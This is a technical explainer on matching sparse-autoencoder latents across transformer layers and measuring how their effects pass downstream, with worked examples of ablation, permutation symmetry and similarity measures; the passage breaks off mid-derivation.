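# Identifying interpretability features across layers and measuring how their effects pass downstream

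## Layers, the residual stream and sparse features

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its output. Much of this work on language models starts from activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to split each list into a small number of components, many of which respond to something a person can recognize, such as a language, a punctuation mark or a legal citation. They usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so each layer has its own set of components. Researchers then need to do further work to establish whether a component at layer 8 represents the same thing as one at layer 20, and whether the first influences the second. Both questions depend on how the output of one layer reaches later layers.

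### How a layer updates the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector of *n* numbers; *n* is 2,048 in the small open model Qwen3-1.7B and 5,120 in the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two sublayers: an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which applies the same nonlinear function at every position separately. Neither sublayer replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

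$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x)$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. The skip connection is the path that carries *x* past a sublayer unchanged. Applying the two formulas layer after layer shows that the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of every attention and MLP block so far. A vector that an early sublayer adds stays in that sum unless a later sublayer's output cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancellation in MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions.

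The formulas leave out normalization, which each sublayer applies to its input before doing anything else. Gemma 2, an open model family from Google, uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Gemma 2 normalizes at the end of each block as well as at the start (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024, *Gemma Scope*). All of this happens inside attention( ) and MLP( ), so the addition to the stream remains exact. But what a sublayer receives depends on the size of the whole vector, so a large addition in one direction shrinks everything else at the next sublayer's input. Elhage and colleagues set normalization aside because it merges into the neighboring weights, apart from a scaling factor that varies with the input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same simplification in *Understanding AI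 from the Inside*, a survey of the field. This is reasonable for studying weights but riskier in experiments that alter the stream, because the alteration also changes the scaling factor.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

There is little reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be interpretable, because one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. The neurons inside an MLP can't be freely rotated in this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Some of these neurons respond to a single recognizable thing, but many others respond strongly to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic.

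The leading explanation is superposition. A model that predicts text can use many features (names, languages, syntactic roles, facts, tones of voice), probably far more than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used small ReLU networks to show that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colors in two dimensions. Suppose the three color directions have length 1 and sit 120 degrees apart. If only red is present, at strength 1, the vector's dot product is 1 with the red direction and −0.5 with green and blue. Setting negative readings to zero then gives the correct strength for all three colors. If red and green are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5, half its true value, because each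 adds −0.5 to the other's reading. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once, which is plausible for text because a given sentence involves very few of the things a sentence could be about.

Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite work in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons for all its features, and they note that sparse methods can find interpretable components even without superposition. The assumption that features are straight directions also has counterexamples. The methods below rest on the weaker claim that many useful features correspond roughly to directions and that only a few are active at a time.

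### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a language model, whose own weights stay fixed. It has *M* components called latents, with *M* well above *n*; a typical ratio is 16 to 1. For an activation vector *x*, latent *i* computes

$$a_i = e_i \cdot x + b_i, \qquad z_i = \sigma(a_i),$$

and the SAE then rebuilds the vector as

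$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, d_i .$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoder direction, which determines when the latent fires; $d_i$ is the decoder direction, which is what the latent contributes when it fires; $b_i$ and $c$ are learned offsets; and $z_i$ is the activation. The full set of latents is a dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, one of the first applications to language models, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) forced $e_i$ and $d_i$ to be equal, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should also define it. Lieberum and colleagues start the two directions out aligned, but the directions can diverge during training.

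The function σ is the activation rule. Three rules are in common use, and the example column shows each one applied to the same four latents, with *a* = (2.0, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5).

| Rule | Definition | Resulting *z* | Source of sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $z_i = \max(0, a_i)$ | (2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0) | penalty on the sum of activations |
| JumpReLU | $z_i = a_i$ if $a_i > \theta_i$, otherwise 0 | (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0) with every θ = 0.5 | penalty on the number of active latents |
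| TopK | $z_i = a_i$ if it is among the *k* largest, otherwise 0 | (2.0, 0, 0, 0) with *k* = 1 | the choice of *k* |

Training minimizes a loss that trades accuracy against sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the use of latents. Ideally *S* would be the number of nonzero activations, written $\lVert z \rVert_0$ or L0. But this count doesn't change when a nonzero activation changes slightly, so gradient descent can't use it. Early SAEs used the sum of the activations (the L1 norm) instead, which makes the activations too small. For example, if there is one latent with true strength *s* and a decoder direction of length 1, the loss is $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and its minimum is at $z = s - \lambda/2$. Every activation is too small by this same amount, $\lambda/2$.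 The SAE could also lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate. Designers prevent this by holding each $d_i$ at length 1.

JumpReLU SAEs return to penalizing the number of active latents and approximate the missing gradient during training. TopK SAEs need no penalty, since *k* fixes the number of active latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adopted TopK and scaled it to 16 million latents on GPT-4. TopK can affect causal measurements because a latent can switch off with no change in its own $a_i$ when another latent grows and pushes it out of the top *k*. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent's activation depends only on its own $a_i$.

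No dictionary rebuilds the vector perfectly. What it misses is the reconstruction error, $r = x - \hat{x}$, and with it the decomposition is exact:

$$x = c + \sum_i z_i d_i + r .$$

The error can carry information that the model uses. One way to test this is to replace *x* with $\hat{x}$ during a forward pass and measure how much worse the model predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with their largest SAE, the loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2 percent on an older measure, which compares this rise in loss with the rise from setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues rightly distrust that measure, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

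### Where dictionaries sit in the model

Researchers can train an SAE on any vector in the model. Lieberum and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Their main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design on five sizes of Gemma 3 and added some crosscoders, which span layers, and transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covered seven Qwen models, with a separate SAE for each layer, but only on the residual stream. For Qwen3-8B, that means 36 SAEs of about 64,000 latents each, at each of two sparsity settings.

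A residual-stream dictionary describes everything that has accumulated so far, while a dictionary on an MLP or attention output describes a single addition. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction errors also hurt the model's predictions more in the stream than at the other two sites, though the SAEs missed about the same share of variance. They suspect this is because all later layers depend on the stream, whereas one sublayer's output is a small part of it. In both Gemma suites, the attention SAEs take the concatenated outputs of the attention heads before the final matrix, $W_O$, maps them into the residual stream. A decoder direction from these SAEs has to pass through $W_O$, and in Gemma through a normalization, before one can compare it with a direction in the stream.

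With many dictionaries in play, each symbol needs a layer. A superscript supplies it:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x^{\ell}$ | residual stream after layer ℓ, at one token position |
| $x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell}$ | residual stream between the attention block and the MLP of layer ℓ |
| $z_i^{\ell}$ | activation of latent *i* in the dictionary of layer ℓ |
| $e_i^{\ell},\ d_i^{\ell}$ | encoder and decoder directions of that latent |
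| $r^{\ell}$ | reconstruction error of that dictionary |
| $\tilde{x},\ \tilde{z}$ | values after an intervention |

Layer numbering has no common standard. The Gemma Scope suites number layers from 0 and Qwen-Scope numbers them from 1, so "layer 12" is the thirteenth block in Gemma Scope and the twelfth in Qwen-Scope.

### Latents and features

Lieberum and colleagues distinguish latents from features, though much of the literature calls a latent a feature. In their usage, a latent is a component that the SAE has learned, while a feature is a property that the language model is supposed to represent. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Position*, but they call the component a "feature" and the property a "concept". Barez and colleagues say a feature needs more than a good label. Its activation should predict the presence of the concept, and changing it should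 change the related behavior.

Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires mostly on apostrophes, but not on all of them. The same search found two more apostrophe latents, one for contexts like "we'll" and one for contexts like "don't". The dictionary alone does not show whether these latents are three pieces of one feature or three separate features.

Labels can also be unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe latents from text that activated them, then scored each description by how well it predicted the latent's activations on other text. For the first five latents of one dictionary, the correlations ranged from 0.57 ("the number '5'", along with some names and nouns) down to −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object"), so even a label that sounds sensible can have no predictive value.

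### Ablation, patching and steering

To find out what a latent does, researchers have to change it and observe the effects. Ablation removes the latent's contribution, most simply by setting $z_i$ to zero, which is equivalent to subtracting $z_i d_i$ from the stream. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated their main apostrophe latent, the model's score for "s" as the next token fell more than the score for any other token, as expected if the latent helps complete words like "let's".

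*The Hydra Effect* (2023), which deals with ablations of whole model components, warns that setting activations to zero typically puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. The alternatives are to insert the average activation, or to insert activations from other inputs one at a time and average the resulting effects. These two methods can give different results, since the effect of inserting the average activation need not equal the average effect of inserting each activation separately.

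Patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. For a set *F* of latents, with $\tilde{z}_j$ from the second run, the new vector is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\tilde{z}_j - z_j)\, d_j .$$

Cunningham and colleagues applied this to sentences in which one person hands something to another, and took the new values from a copy of the sentence with a different recipient. They needed fewer patches to move the model's prediction toward the new name than with principal components, a standard way to decompose vectors. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising puts an activation from an intact prompt into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior, while noising does the reverse to test whether it is necessary. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), some authors use the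 term "activation patching" loosely, for ablation and even steering.

Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction to the stream, $\tilde{x} = x + \alpha d_i$, with a negative α to suppress it. When an answer to an English prompt switched unwantedly into Chinese, the Qwen Team traced the switch to a strongly active latent, number 6,159, and suppressing that latent kept the answer in English. This is a single hand-picked case, and Peng and colleagues describe a larger comparison in which prompting and fine-tuning both controlled outputs better than SAE steering did. Steering can still be used to test what a direction does. Unlike zero ablation, steering with a fixed α changes the stream even where the latent is inactive.

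A three-dimensional example shows the arithmetic of an ablation. Let *x* = (1.4, 1.6, 1.0), and let the dictionary have two active latents and no offset. The first has *z* = 2 and *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0); the second has *z* = 0.9 and *d* = (0, 0, 1). The reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6, 0.9), which leaves an error of (0.2, 0, 0.1). Ablating the first latent gives

$$\tilde{x} = (1.4, 1.6, 1.0) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.2, 0, 1.0).$$

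The subtraction acts directly on *x*, so it keeps the error term. If the experimenter had instead switched the latent off and replaced *x* with the new reconstruction, the stream would have become (0, 0, 0.9), and any downstream change would combine the effects of removing the latent and removing the error term.

The ablation leaves the third coordinate at 1.0, but its value at the next sublayer's input rises from 0.74 to 1.70. This is because RMSNorm, leaving out its learned weights, divides the original vector by 1.36 and the ablated one by 0.59. In a real model, one latent usually makes up a much smaller part of the vector, so the distortion is milder. Still, a later latent can change after an ablation even if it is unrelated to the direction that the experimenter removed.

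## Why a latent's index carries no identity across layers

A dictionary stores its latents as a numbered list. Once training has finished, latent 4,012 in that list always refers to the same pair of encoder and decoder directions. But latent 4,012 at layer 12 has no more in common with latent 4,012 at layer 13 than with any other latent there. Reordering the latents leaves the training loss unchanged, so training favors no particular order, and researchers normally train the dictionaries of different layers separately.

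### The loss and the training procedure

Let π be any reordering of the *M* latents in a dictionary. Build a second dictionary by giving position *i* everything that belonged to latent π(*i*), including its threshold if it has one:

$$e'_i = e_{\pi(i)}, \qquad b'_i = b_{\pi(i)}, \qquad d'_i = d_{\pi(i)} .$$

Each activation moves along with its latent, so $z'_i = z_{\pi(i)}$, and the reconstruction is the same sum with its terms in a different order:

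$$\hat{x}' = c + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_{\pi(i)}\, d_{\pi(i)} = c + \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j\, d_j = \hat{x} .$$

The sparsity penalty is also a sum or a count over all latents, so reordering them doesn't change it either. A dictionary of 16,384 latents therefore has 16,384! orderings with the same loss. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, use this to shrink a finished SAE without retraining. They sort its latents by mean squared activation and keep only the first part of the list. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, notes a small exception for TopK dictionaries. If two latents tie for the last place and the code breaks ties by position, reordering can change which one stays active.

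Equal loss does not settle the matter, since a training procedure could still steer toward one order among many equally good ones. The missing step comes from Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, who worked it out for the neurons inside an MLP. Write $\theta_0$ for the random starting weights and *A* for the whole training procedure. Standard optimizers such as SGD and Adam treat every neuron alike, so training from a reordered start gives the reordered result:

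$$A(\pi(\theta_0)) = \pi(A(\theta_0)) .$$

Standard initialization also treats every neuron alike, so $\pi(\theta_0)$ is exactly as probable as $\theta_0$. Every final order is therefore equally probable. An SAE has the same structure, with latents in place of neurons, so the same argument applies. The argument would fail if the learning rate depended on a neuron's position, or if training switched neurons off according to a fixed list of positions.

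In an experiment by Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), reported in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, ordinary SAEs showed no sign of sorting their latents in a natural order, such as most common features first. They trained SAEs with 100 latents on artificial data generated from 100 known directions, some far more frequent than others. They then matched the learned latents to the true directions and computed the rank correlation between the two orders, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ordinary SAEs averaged 0.016 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.128. Random orderings of 100 items average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.10.

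The remaining premise, that the dictionaries at two layers start from independent random weights, depends on how the SAEs were trained and could be false in a given case. If someone used the same random seed at every layer, or initialized each layer's dictionary from the previous one, the indices might still partly correspond across layers.

### How many same-index pairs correspond by chance

Suppose that every latent at layer A has exactly one counterpart at layer B and that the two orders are independent. The counterpart of latent *i* is then equally likely to sit at any of the *M* positions, so it has index *i* with probability 1/*M*. The expected number of latents whose counterpart has the same index is

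$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{M} = 1 ,$$

whatever the size of the dictionary. With 16,384 latents, one pair is about 0.006 percent of the total. There is also a chance of about 37 percent that no pair at all lines up. If some latents have no counterpart, the expected number falls below one.

The dictionaries that Lieberum and colleagues released for Gemma 2 2B include one with about 16,400 latents for each of the model's 26 layers. Comparing every latent with the same-numbered latent one layer up takes about 410,000 comparisons, and only about 25 of them would pair latents that represent the same feature.

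### An example with three latents

Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be three directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The dictionary at layer A lists them in the order 1, 2, 3 and the dictionary at layer B lists them in the order 3, 1, 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each encoder direction equals its decoder direction, that there are no offsets, and that the layers in between pass the residual stream on unchanged. The cosines between the decoder directions, with layer A in the rows and layer B in the columns, are

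$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Each latent at A has a counterpart at B with a cosine of 1, but the two have different indices. The same-index pairs, which lie on the diagonal, all have a cosine of 0.

Now take an input with $x = u_1 + 2u_2 + 0.5u_3$ and ablate latent 2 of layer A, whose activation is 2.

| Latent | Direction | Before ablation | After ablation |
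|---|---|---|---|
| A, latent 1 | $u_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| A, latent 2 | $u_2$ | 2 | 0 |
| A, latent 3 | $u_3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, latent 1 | $u_3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, latent 2 | $u_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| B, latent 3 | $u_2$ | 2 | 0 |

Latent 3 of layer B falls by 2, the full amount of the ablation, while latent 2 of layer B doesn't change. An experimenter who looked only at latent 2 of layer B would wrongly conclude that the ablation had no effect downstream.

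Matching latents by index can also make two different features look like one. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ tend to occur in the same texts, latent 2 of A and latent 2 of B will often be active together, and their correlation could be mistaken for evidence that one feature persists. Any other pair of latents for co-occurring features would also be correlated.

### The unpermuted baseline on Gemma 2

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, tested whether index order carries over between neighboring layers of Gemma 2. Their method, SAE Match, reorders latents to bring the parameters of two dictionaries as close together as possible. As a baseline, which they call vanilla matching, they kept the original order and measured the squared difference between same-index latents. The error was high for all the SAE parameters they compared, and they concluded that nothing guarantees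 a stable order from one layer to the next.

SAE Match's lower error than the unpermuted baseline is weak evidence that features persist, because SAE Match reorders latents to make the squared difference small and would beat the baseline even on two unrelated dictionaries. The baseline is better evidence about whether indices carry identity, because if they did, same-index pairs would have a low error before any reordering. For decoder directions of length 1, the squared difference is 2 minus twice the cosine, which is 0 for identical directions and close to 2 for unrelated ones. A sharper test would compare same-index pairs with random pairs, which should show no difference if the permutation argument is right.

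The result also helps with the worry about shared random seeds. Whatever seeds went into these dictionaries, the numbering did not line up.

### Indices that do carry something

Some other kinds of index in a language model do persist, though how far depends on what is being compared.

| Same index of a... | at another layer of the model | in a fine-tuned descendant | in a separately initialized model |
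|---|---|---|---|
| residual-stream coordinate | same position in the running sum | almost always the same | unrelated |
| MLP neuron | unrelated | same neuron, trained further | unrelated |
| latent from a separately trained SAE | unrelated | unrelated | unrelated |

Residual-stream coordinates keep their index through all the layers of a model because the skip connection adds coordinate by coordinate. Coordinate 17 after layer 9 is coordinate 17 before layer 9 plus whatever the two sublayers wrote there. Reordering the coordinates at layer 9 alone would break this sum, but Sweeney proves that the model's behavior stays the same if one applies a single reordering at every layer and adjusts the weights to match. A coordinate with a stable index need not have a readable meaning. But because the decoder directions of layer A and layer B are vectors in the same coordinate system, it makes sense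 to take the cosine between them even though the latents' indices are unrelated.

Each MLP has its own list of neurons, and reordering that list, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices, doesn't change the input to any other layer. Neuron 500 of layer 8 and neuron 500 of layer 9 are therefore as unrelated as two latents with the same index at different layers.

A fine-tuned model, by contrast, should keep its parent's neuron order, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and nothing in it swaps neurons around. Zhu and colleagues used this to test whether one model descends from another. They match the neurons of two models by similarity and measure how close the matching comes to the original order. For Llama 2 7B and four models fine-tuned from it, the probability of such close agreement by chance was too small for a 64-bit number to represent, even though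 one of the four, Llemma, had trained on a further 750 billion tokens. Against four models with the same architecture but independent starting weights, the version of the test that uses weights gave probabilities from 0.16 to 0.60, as expected for random orders. Zhu and colleagues also trained two near-identical OLMo 7B models on the same dataset, with different starting weights and a different order of training data. The neurons of these two models did not align either, so a shared architecture and shared data are not enough to fix the numbering.

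Sweeney finds the same pattern for coordinates. Every coordinate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had its best match at the same index in its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In Qwen2-1.5B, which was pretrained separately, only 0.2 percent did, or about 3 of 1,536, close to the one match expected by chance. Independently trained models may differ by more than the order of their coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that the residual streams of small, independently trained models, up to Pythia-70m, differ by an almost uniformly random rotation. If so, a coordinate of one model corresponds to a mixture of many coordinates in the other.

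A dictionary can also inherit its numbering from an earlier dictionary. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take a dictionary trained on a model before fine-tuning and train it further to follow how the model's features change. Latent *i* of the new dictionary starts out as latent *i* of the old one, so the shared index indicates a common origin. After further training, though, the latent may no longer respond to the same thing.

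Crosscoders tie the index by design. As the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, sets out, a crosscoder computes one activation $z_i$ and uses it at every layer *m* with a separate decoder direction:

$$\hat{x}^{m} = c^{m} + \sum_{i} z_i\, d_i^{m} .$$

Reordering the decoder directions at one layer alone would attach them to the wrong activations and raise the loss, so only reordering all layers together leaves the loss unchanged. Index *i* refers to the same latent at every layer by design, though its decoder directions $d_i^{m}$ may differ between layers.

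Making the loss depend on a latent's position also gives the index a meaning. Wang and colleagues do this with ordered SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct the activation from the first latent alone, from the first two, and so on. This rewards putting the most useful latents first. On the artificial data described above, ordered SAEs reached a rank correlation of 0.73 with the true order. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, apply the same idea to only a handful of nested groups, so the loss doesn't determine the order within each group.

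Even if a dictionary were perfectly ordered, comparing latents with the same index across layers would not be safe, because the index would only give a latent's rank. Suppose layer B has 100 latents in the same order as layer A, except that the last one has moved to the front. The rank correlation is still 0.94, but the other 99 latents have each shifted by one place, so no index matches.

### Whether reordering is only bookkeeping

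If layer B only lists layer A's latents in a different order, the mismatch is easy to fix. A researcher can find that order once, renumber layer B to match layer A, and use the indices across both layers from then on. This works in the three-latent example.

Renumbering works there because both dictionaries contain the same three directions. In general, it solves the problem only if there is some reordering μ for which latent *i* at layer A and latent μ(*i*) at layer B are the same feature for every *i*. The permutation argument doesn't establish whether a real model has such a reordering. The fact that a matching algorithm returns an answer doesn't establish this either, because it always returns a complete set of pairs for two lists of equal length, however bad some of the pairs are.

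The available evidence is against a complete one-to-one correspondence. Balagansky and colleagues paired the latents of layers 19 and 20 in Gemma 2 and sorted the pairs by error. The latents in low-error pairs had similar meanings, but for those in high-error pairs, they found no similar feature at the other layer. They acknowledge that some features do not fit a one-to-one matching. Part of the mismatch may come from the SAEs rather than the language model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that even two dictionaries for the same activations can differ in content when only the random seed changes.

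The dictionary at one layer may also divide a feature more finely than the dictionary at another. The apostrophe latents that Cunningham and colleagues found show how this could happen. One layer might have a single latent for all apostrophes, while the next has one for contexts like "we'll" and another for contexts like "don't". Renumbering could not make these dictionaries agree, because the single latent would have two counterparts and could share an index with only one of them.

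## What makes two latents the same feature

Two latents can match in the direction they write, the tokens they fire on, or their effect on the model's predictions. A pair that matches in one of these respects can differ in the others, so researchers use several tests of sameness. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) exactly defines three tests, which compare decoder directions, activations across inputs, and effects on the model's output. It leaves out a fourth test, whether the two latents have similar verbal descriptions.

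### Directions, activations and effects

Take latent *i* from dictionary A and latent *j* from dictionary B, where both dictionaries describe activations *x* from the same place in the same model. Every decoder direction has length 1, and E stands for the average over token positions in a chosen body of text. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two directions:

$$s_{\text{dec}}(i,j) = d_i \cdot d_j .$$

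Co-activation measures whether the latents fire on the same tokens and with proportional strength:

$$\rho_{\text{act}}(i,j) = \frac{E[z_i z_j]}{\sqrt{E[z_i^2]\;E[z_j^2]}} .$$

If latent *i* has activations (2, 0, 1, 0) on four tokens and latent *j* has (1, 0, 2, 0), their co-activation is 4/5 = 0.8. Activations are never negative, so the value lies between 0 and 1. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure doesn't subtract averages, so tokens on which both latents are inactive don't affect it.

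The causal measure needs a function *F* that takes *x* to the output of interest, such as the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. Ablating latent *i* changes the output by

$$g_i(x) = F(x - z_i d_i) - F(x),$$

and causal similarity compares these changes input by input:

$$s_{\text{caus}}(i,j) = \frac{E[g_i \cdot g_j]}{\sqrt{E\lVert g_i\rVert^2\;E\lVert g_j\rVert^2}} .$$

### Why direction and activation can disagree completely

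Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two examples that neither decoder similarity nor co-activation limits the other, even in dictionaries that reconstruct every activation exactly.

In one example, every activation is a multiple of a single direction, *x* = *zu*, where the strength *z* is sometimes below 2 and sometimes above it. One latent fires only when *z* is at most 2, another fires only when *z* exceeds 2, and both write along *u*. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their co-activation is 0. An ordinary ReLU encoder can't implement this, because along a single direction its activation can't rise and then drop to zero. But it can produce the same result if *x* is instead *u* plus one of two context directions, $c_1$ or $c_2$, with all three orthogonal. One latent reads $c_1$ and writes *u*, another reads $c_2$ and writes *u*, and two more latents reconstruct the contexts. The two latents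 that write *u* never fire together.

In the other example, *x* = *z*($u_1$ + $u_2$), with $u_1$ and $u_2$ at right angles. Two latents both fire with strength *z*, one writing $u_1$ and the other $u_2$, so their decoder similarity is 0 and their co-activation is 1. A sparsity penalty would discourage this arrangement, since one latent along the diagonal could produce the same *x* with activation 1.41*z* instead of a total of 2*z*.

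These examples show what can happen, but not how often. Suvorikova and colleagues trained dictionaries of 64 latents on a very small model, TinyStories-1M. About 1 percent of latents had a partner in another dictionary with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, while about 30 percent had a partner with a co-activation of at least 0.7. This gap somewhat exaggerates how much the two measures disagree, because 16 of the 64 latents could fire on each token, so even unrelated latents fired together fairly often.

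*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested whether a latent with the right direction also fires when its feature is present. Bal used a toy model with known features, so he could check each match directly. Of 22 features with a matching latent (absolute cosine of at least 0.90), 2 had a match that never fired for them in a well-trained SAE, and 17 did in a poor one. Some of these failures come from ignoring the sign of the cosine. If two features point in opposite directions, one latent can count as a match for both but fire for only one. Suvorikova and colleagues keep the sign, which would give the wrong match a score near −1.

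Being the best available match also doesn't make a latent the same feature. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that encoder and decoder comparisons can give the same best match even when the cosine similarities are only moderate.

### How the rest of the model enters the causal measure

For a small change to *x*, the change in output is approximately linear. Let *J* be the Jacobian of *F*, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each entry of *x*. Ablating latent *i* then changes the output by about

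$$q_i = -z_i\, J d_i .$$

If *J* is the same for every input, $J d_i$ is a fixed vector and comes out of the averages:

$$E[q_i \cdot q_j] = E[z_i z_j]\,(J d_i \cdot J d_j), \qquad E\lVert q_i\rVert^2 = E[z_i^2]\,\lVert J d_i\rVert^2 .$$

Putting these into the definition of causal similarity gives a product of two terms:

$$s_{\text{caus}}^{\text{lin}}(i,j) = \rho_{\text{act}}(i,j)\,\times\,\cos(J d_i,\, J d_j) .$$

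The second term is the cosine between the decoder directions after the rest of the model has transformed them. For example, if $d_i$ = (1, 0) and $d_j$ = (0, 1), and *J* sends them to (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), the cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. With a co-activation of 0.9, the causal similarity is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The transformation can also make similar directions dissimilar. Suvorikova and colleagues take two nearly parallel directions and a *J* that ignores their shared component. For instance, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), scaled to length 1, have a cosine of 0.98. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, the latents have opposite effects, and with a co-activation of 0.9 their causal similarity is −0.9. Both effects are small compared with the size of the directions, but the measure doesn't reflect this because it divides by the size of the effects.

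Because the transformed cosine is at most 1, linearized causal similarity cannot exceed co-activation. Two latents that never fire together score 0, even if they write in the same direction and would have the same effect whenever they fired. The measure therefore tests whether two latents have the same effect on the same inputs, which is stricter than testing whether they have the same kind of effect.

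In a real language model, *J* varies with the input, so the product formula no longer holds exactly. A similar upper bound still applies, with co-activation weighted by the size of each latent's effect. The linear approximation can also fail. For example, if *F*(*t*) = *t* + 5*t*³ and *t* moves from 0 to −1, the derivative at 0 gives a predicted change of −1, but the true change is −6.

### Agreement of verbal descriptions

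People often treat two latents as the same feature because both have a label like "legal citations". In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe how to produce such labels at scale. They show a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens on which a latent fires and ask for a short interpretation. They then score the interpretation by how well it predicts where the latent fires, much as Cunningham and colleagues did.

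Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, used this to test whether latents from separately trained dictionaries were the same feature. They had GPT-4.1 rate the similarity of two descriptions on a scale of 1 to 10. Pairs with similar vectors often received nearly identical descriptions, and pairs with dissimilar vectors typically received unrelated ones. This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show that descriptions add evidence when vector similarity is inconclusive.

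Descriptions also depend on which passages the language model is given. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest activations tends to give a precise label that misses much of what the latent responds to, while sampling across the whole range can give a label too vague to be useful. The choice of passages could therefore give one latent two different descriptions, or give two different latents the same broad one. *SAGE* (2025) adds that labels produced in a single pass often fail to capture latents that respond to several distinct patterns.

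Another problem is that most descriptions cover only a latent's inputs, meaning the text that activates it. Paulo and colleagues found a latent at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but its inputs have no simple interpretation. A description of those inputs would be a poor basis for finding the latent's counterpart. Paulo and colleagues instead score such latents by their effect on generated text.

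When a latent's description conflicts with other evidence, the description may be wrong. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, linked latents at different layers by numerical similarity and found groups with similar meanings. They also used pairs of linked latents with apparently unrelated descriptions to find labels that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. Matching descriptions are best used to suggest candidate pairs, which a researcher can then test by checking whether the description of one latent predicts where the other fires.

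### What changes between layers

Suvorikova and colleagues define their measures only for dictionaries at the same site in a model, and their experiments compare SAEs trained from different random starts on the same activations. One can extend the definitions to two layers, but the paper's proofs and experiments don't cover that case.

Co-activation is the easiest measure to apply across layers, since it needs only the activations of both latents at the same token positions. But it can miss a shared feature when attention copies information from one token to a later one, because the two latents then fire at different positions and may score 0.

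Decoder cosine is still possible to compute in the residual stream, where all layers share the same coordinates. But using it as a test of sameness assumes that a direction keeps its meaning from one layer to the next. The causal measure shows why this can fail. Each layer has its own map to the output, because a change at an early layer passes through more sublayers than a change at a late one. Let A now be the earlier layer and B the later one, with Jacobians $J_A$ and $J_B$ from each layer to the output. If both are constant, the product formula becomes

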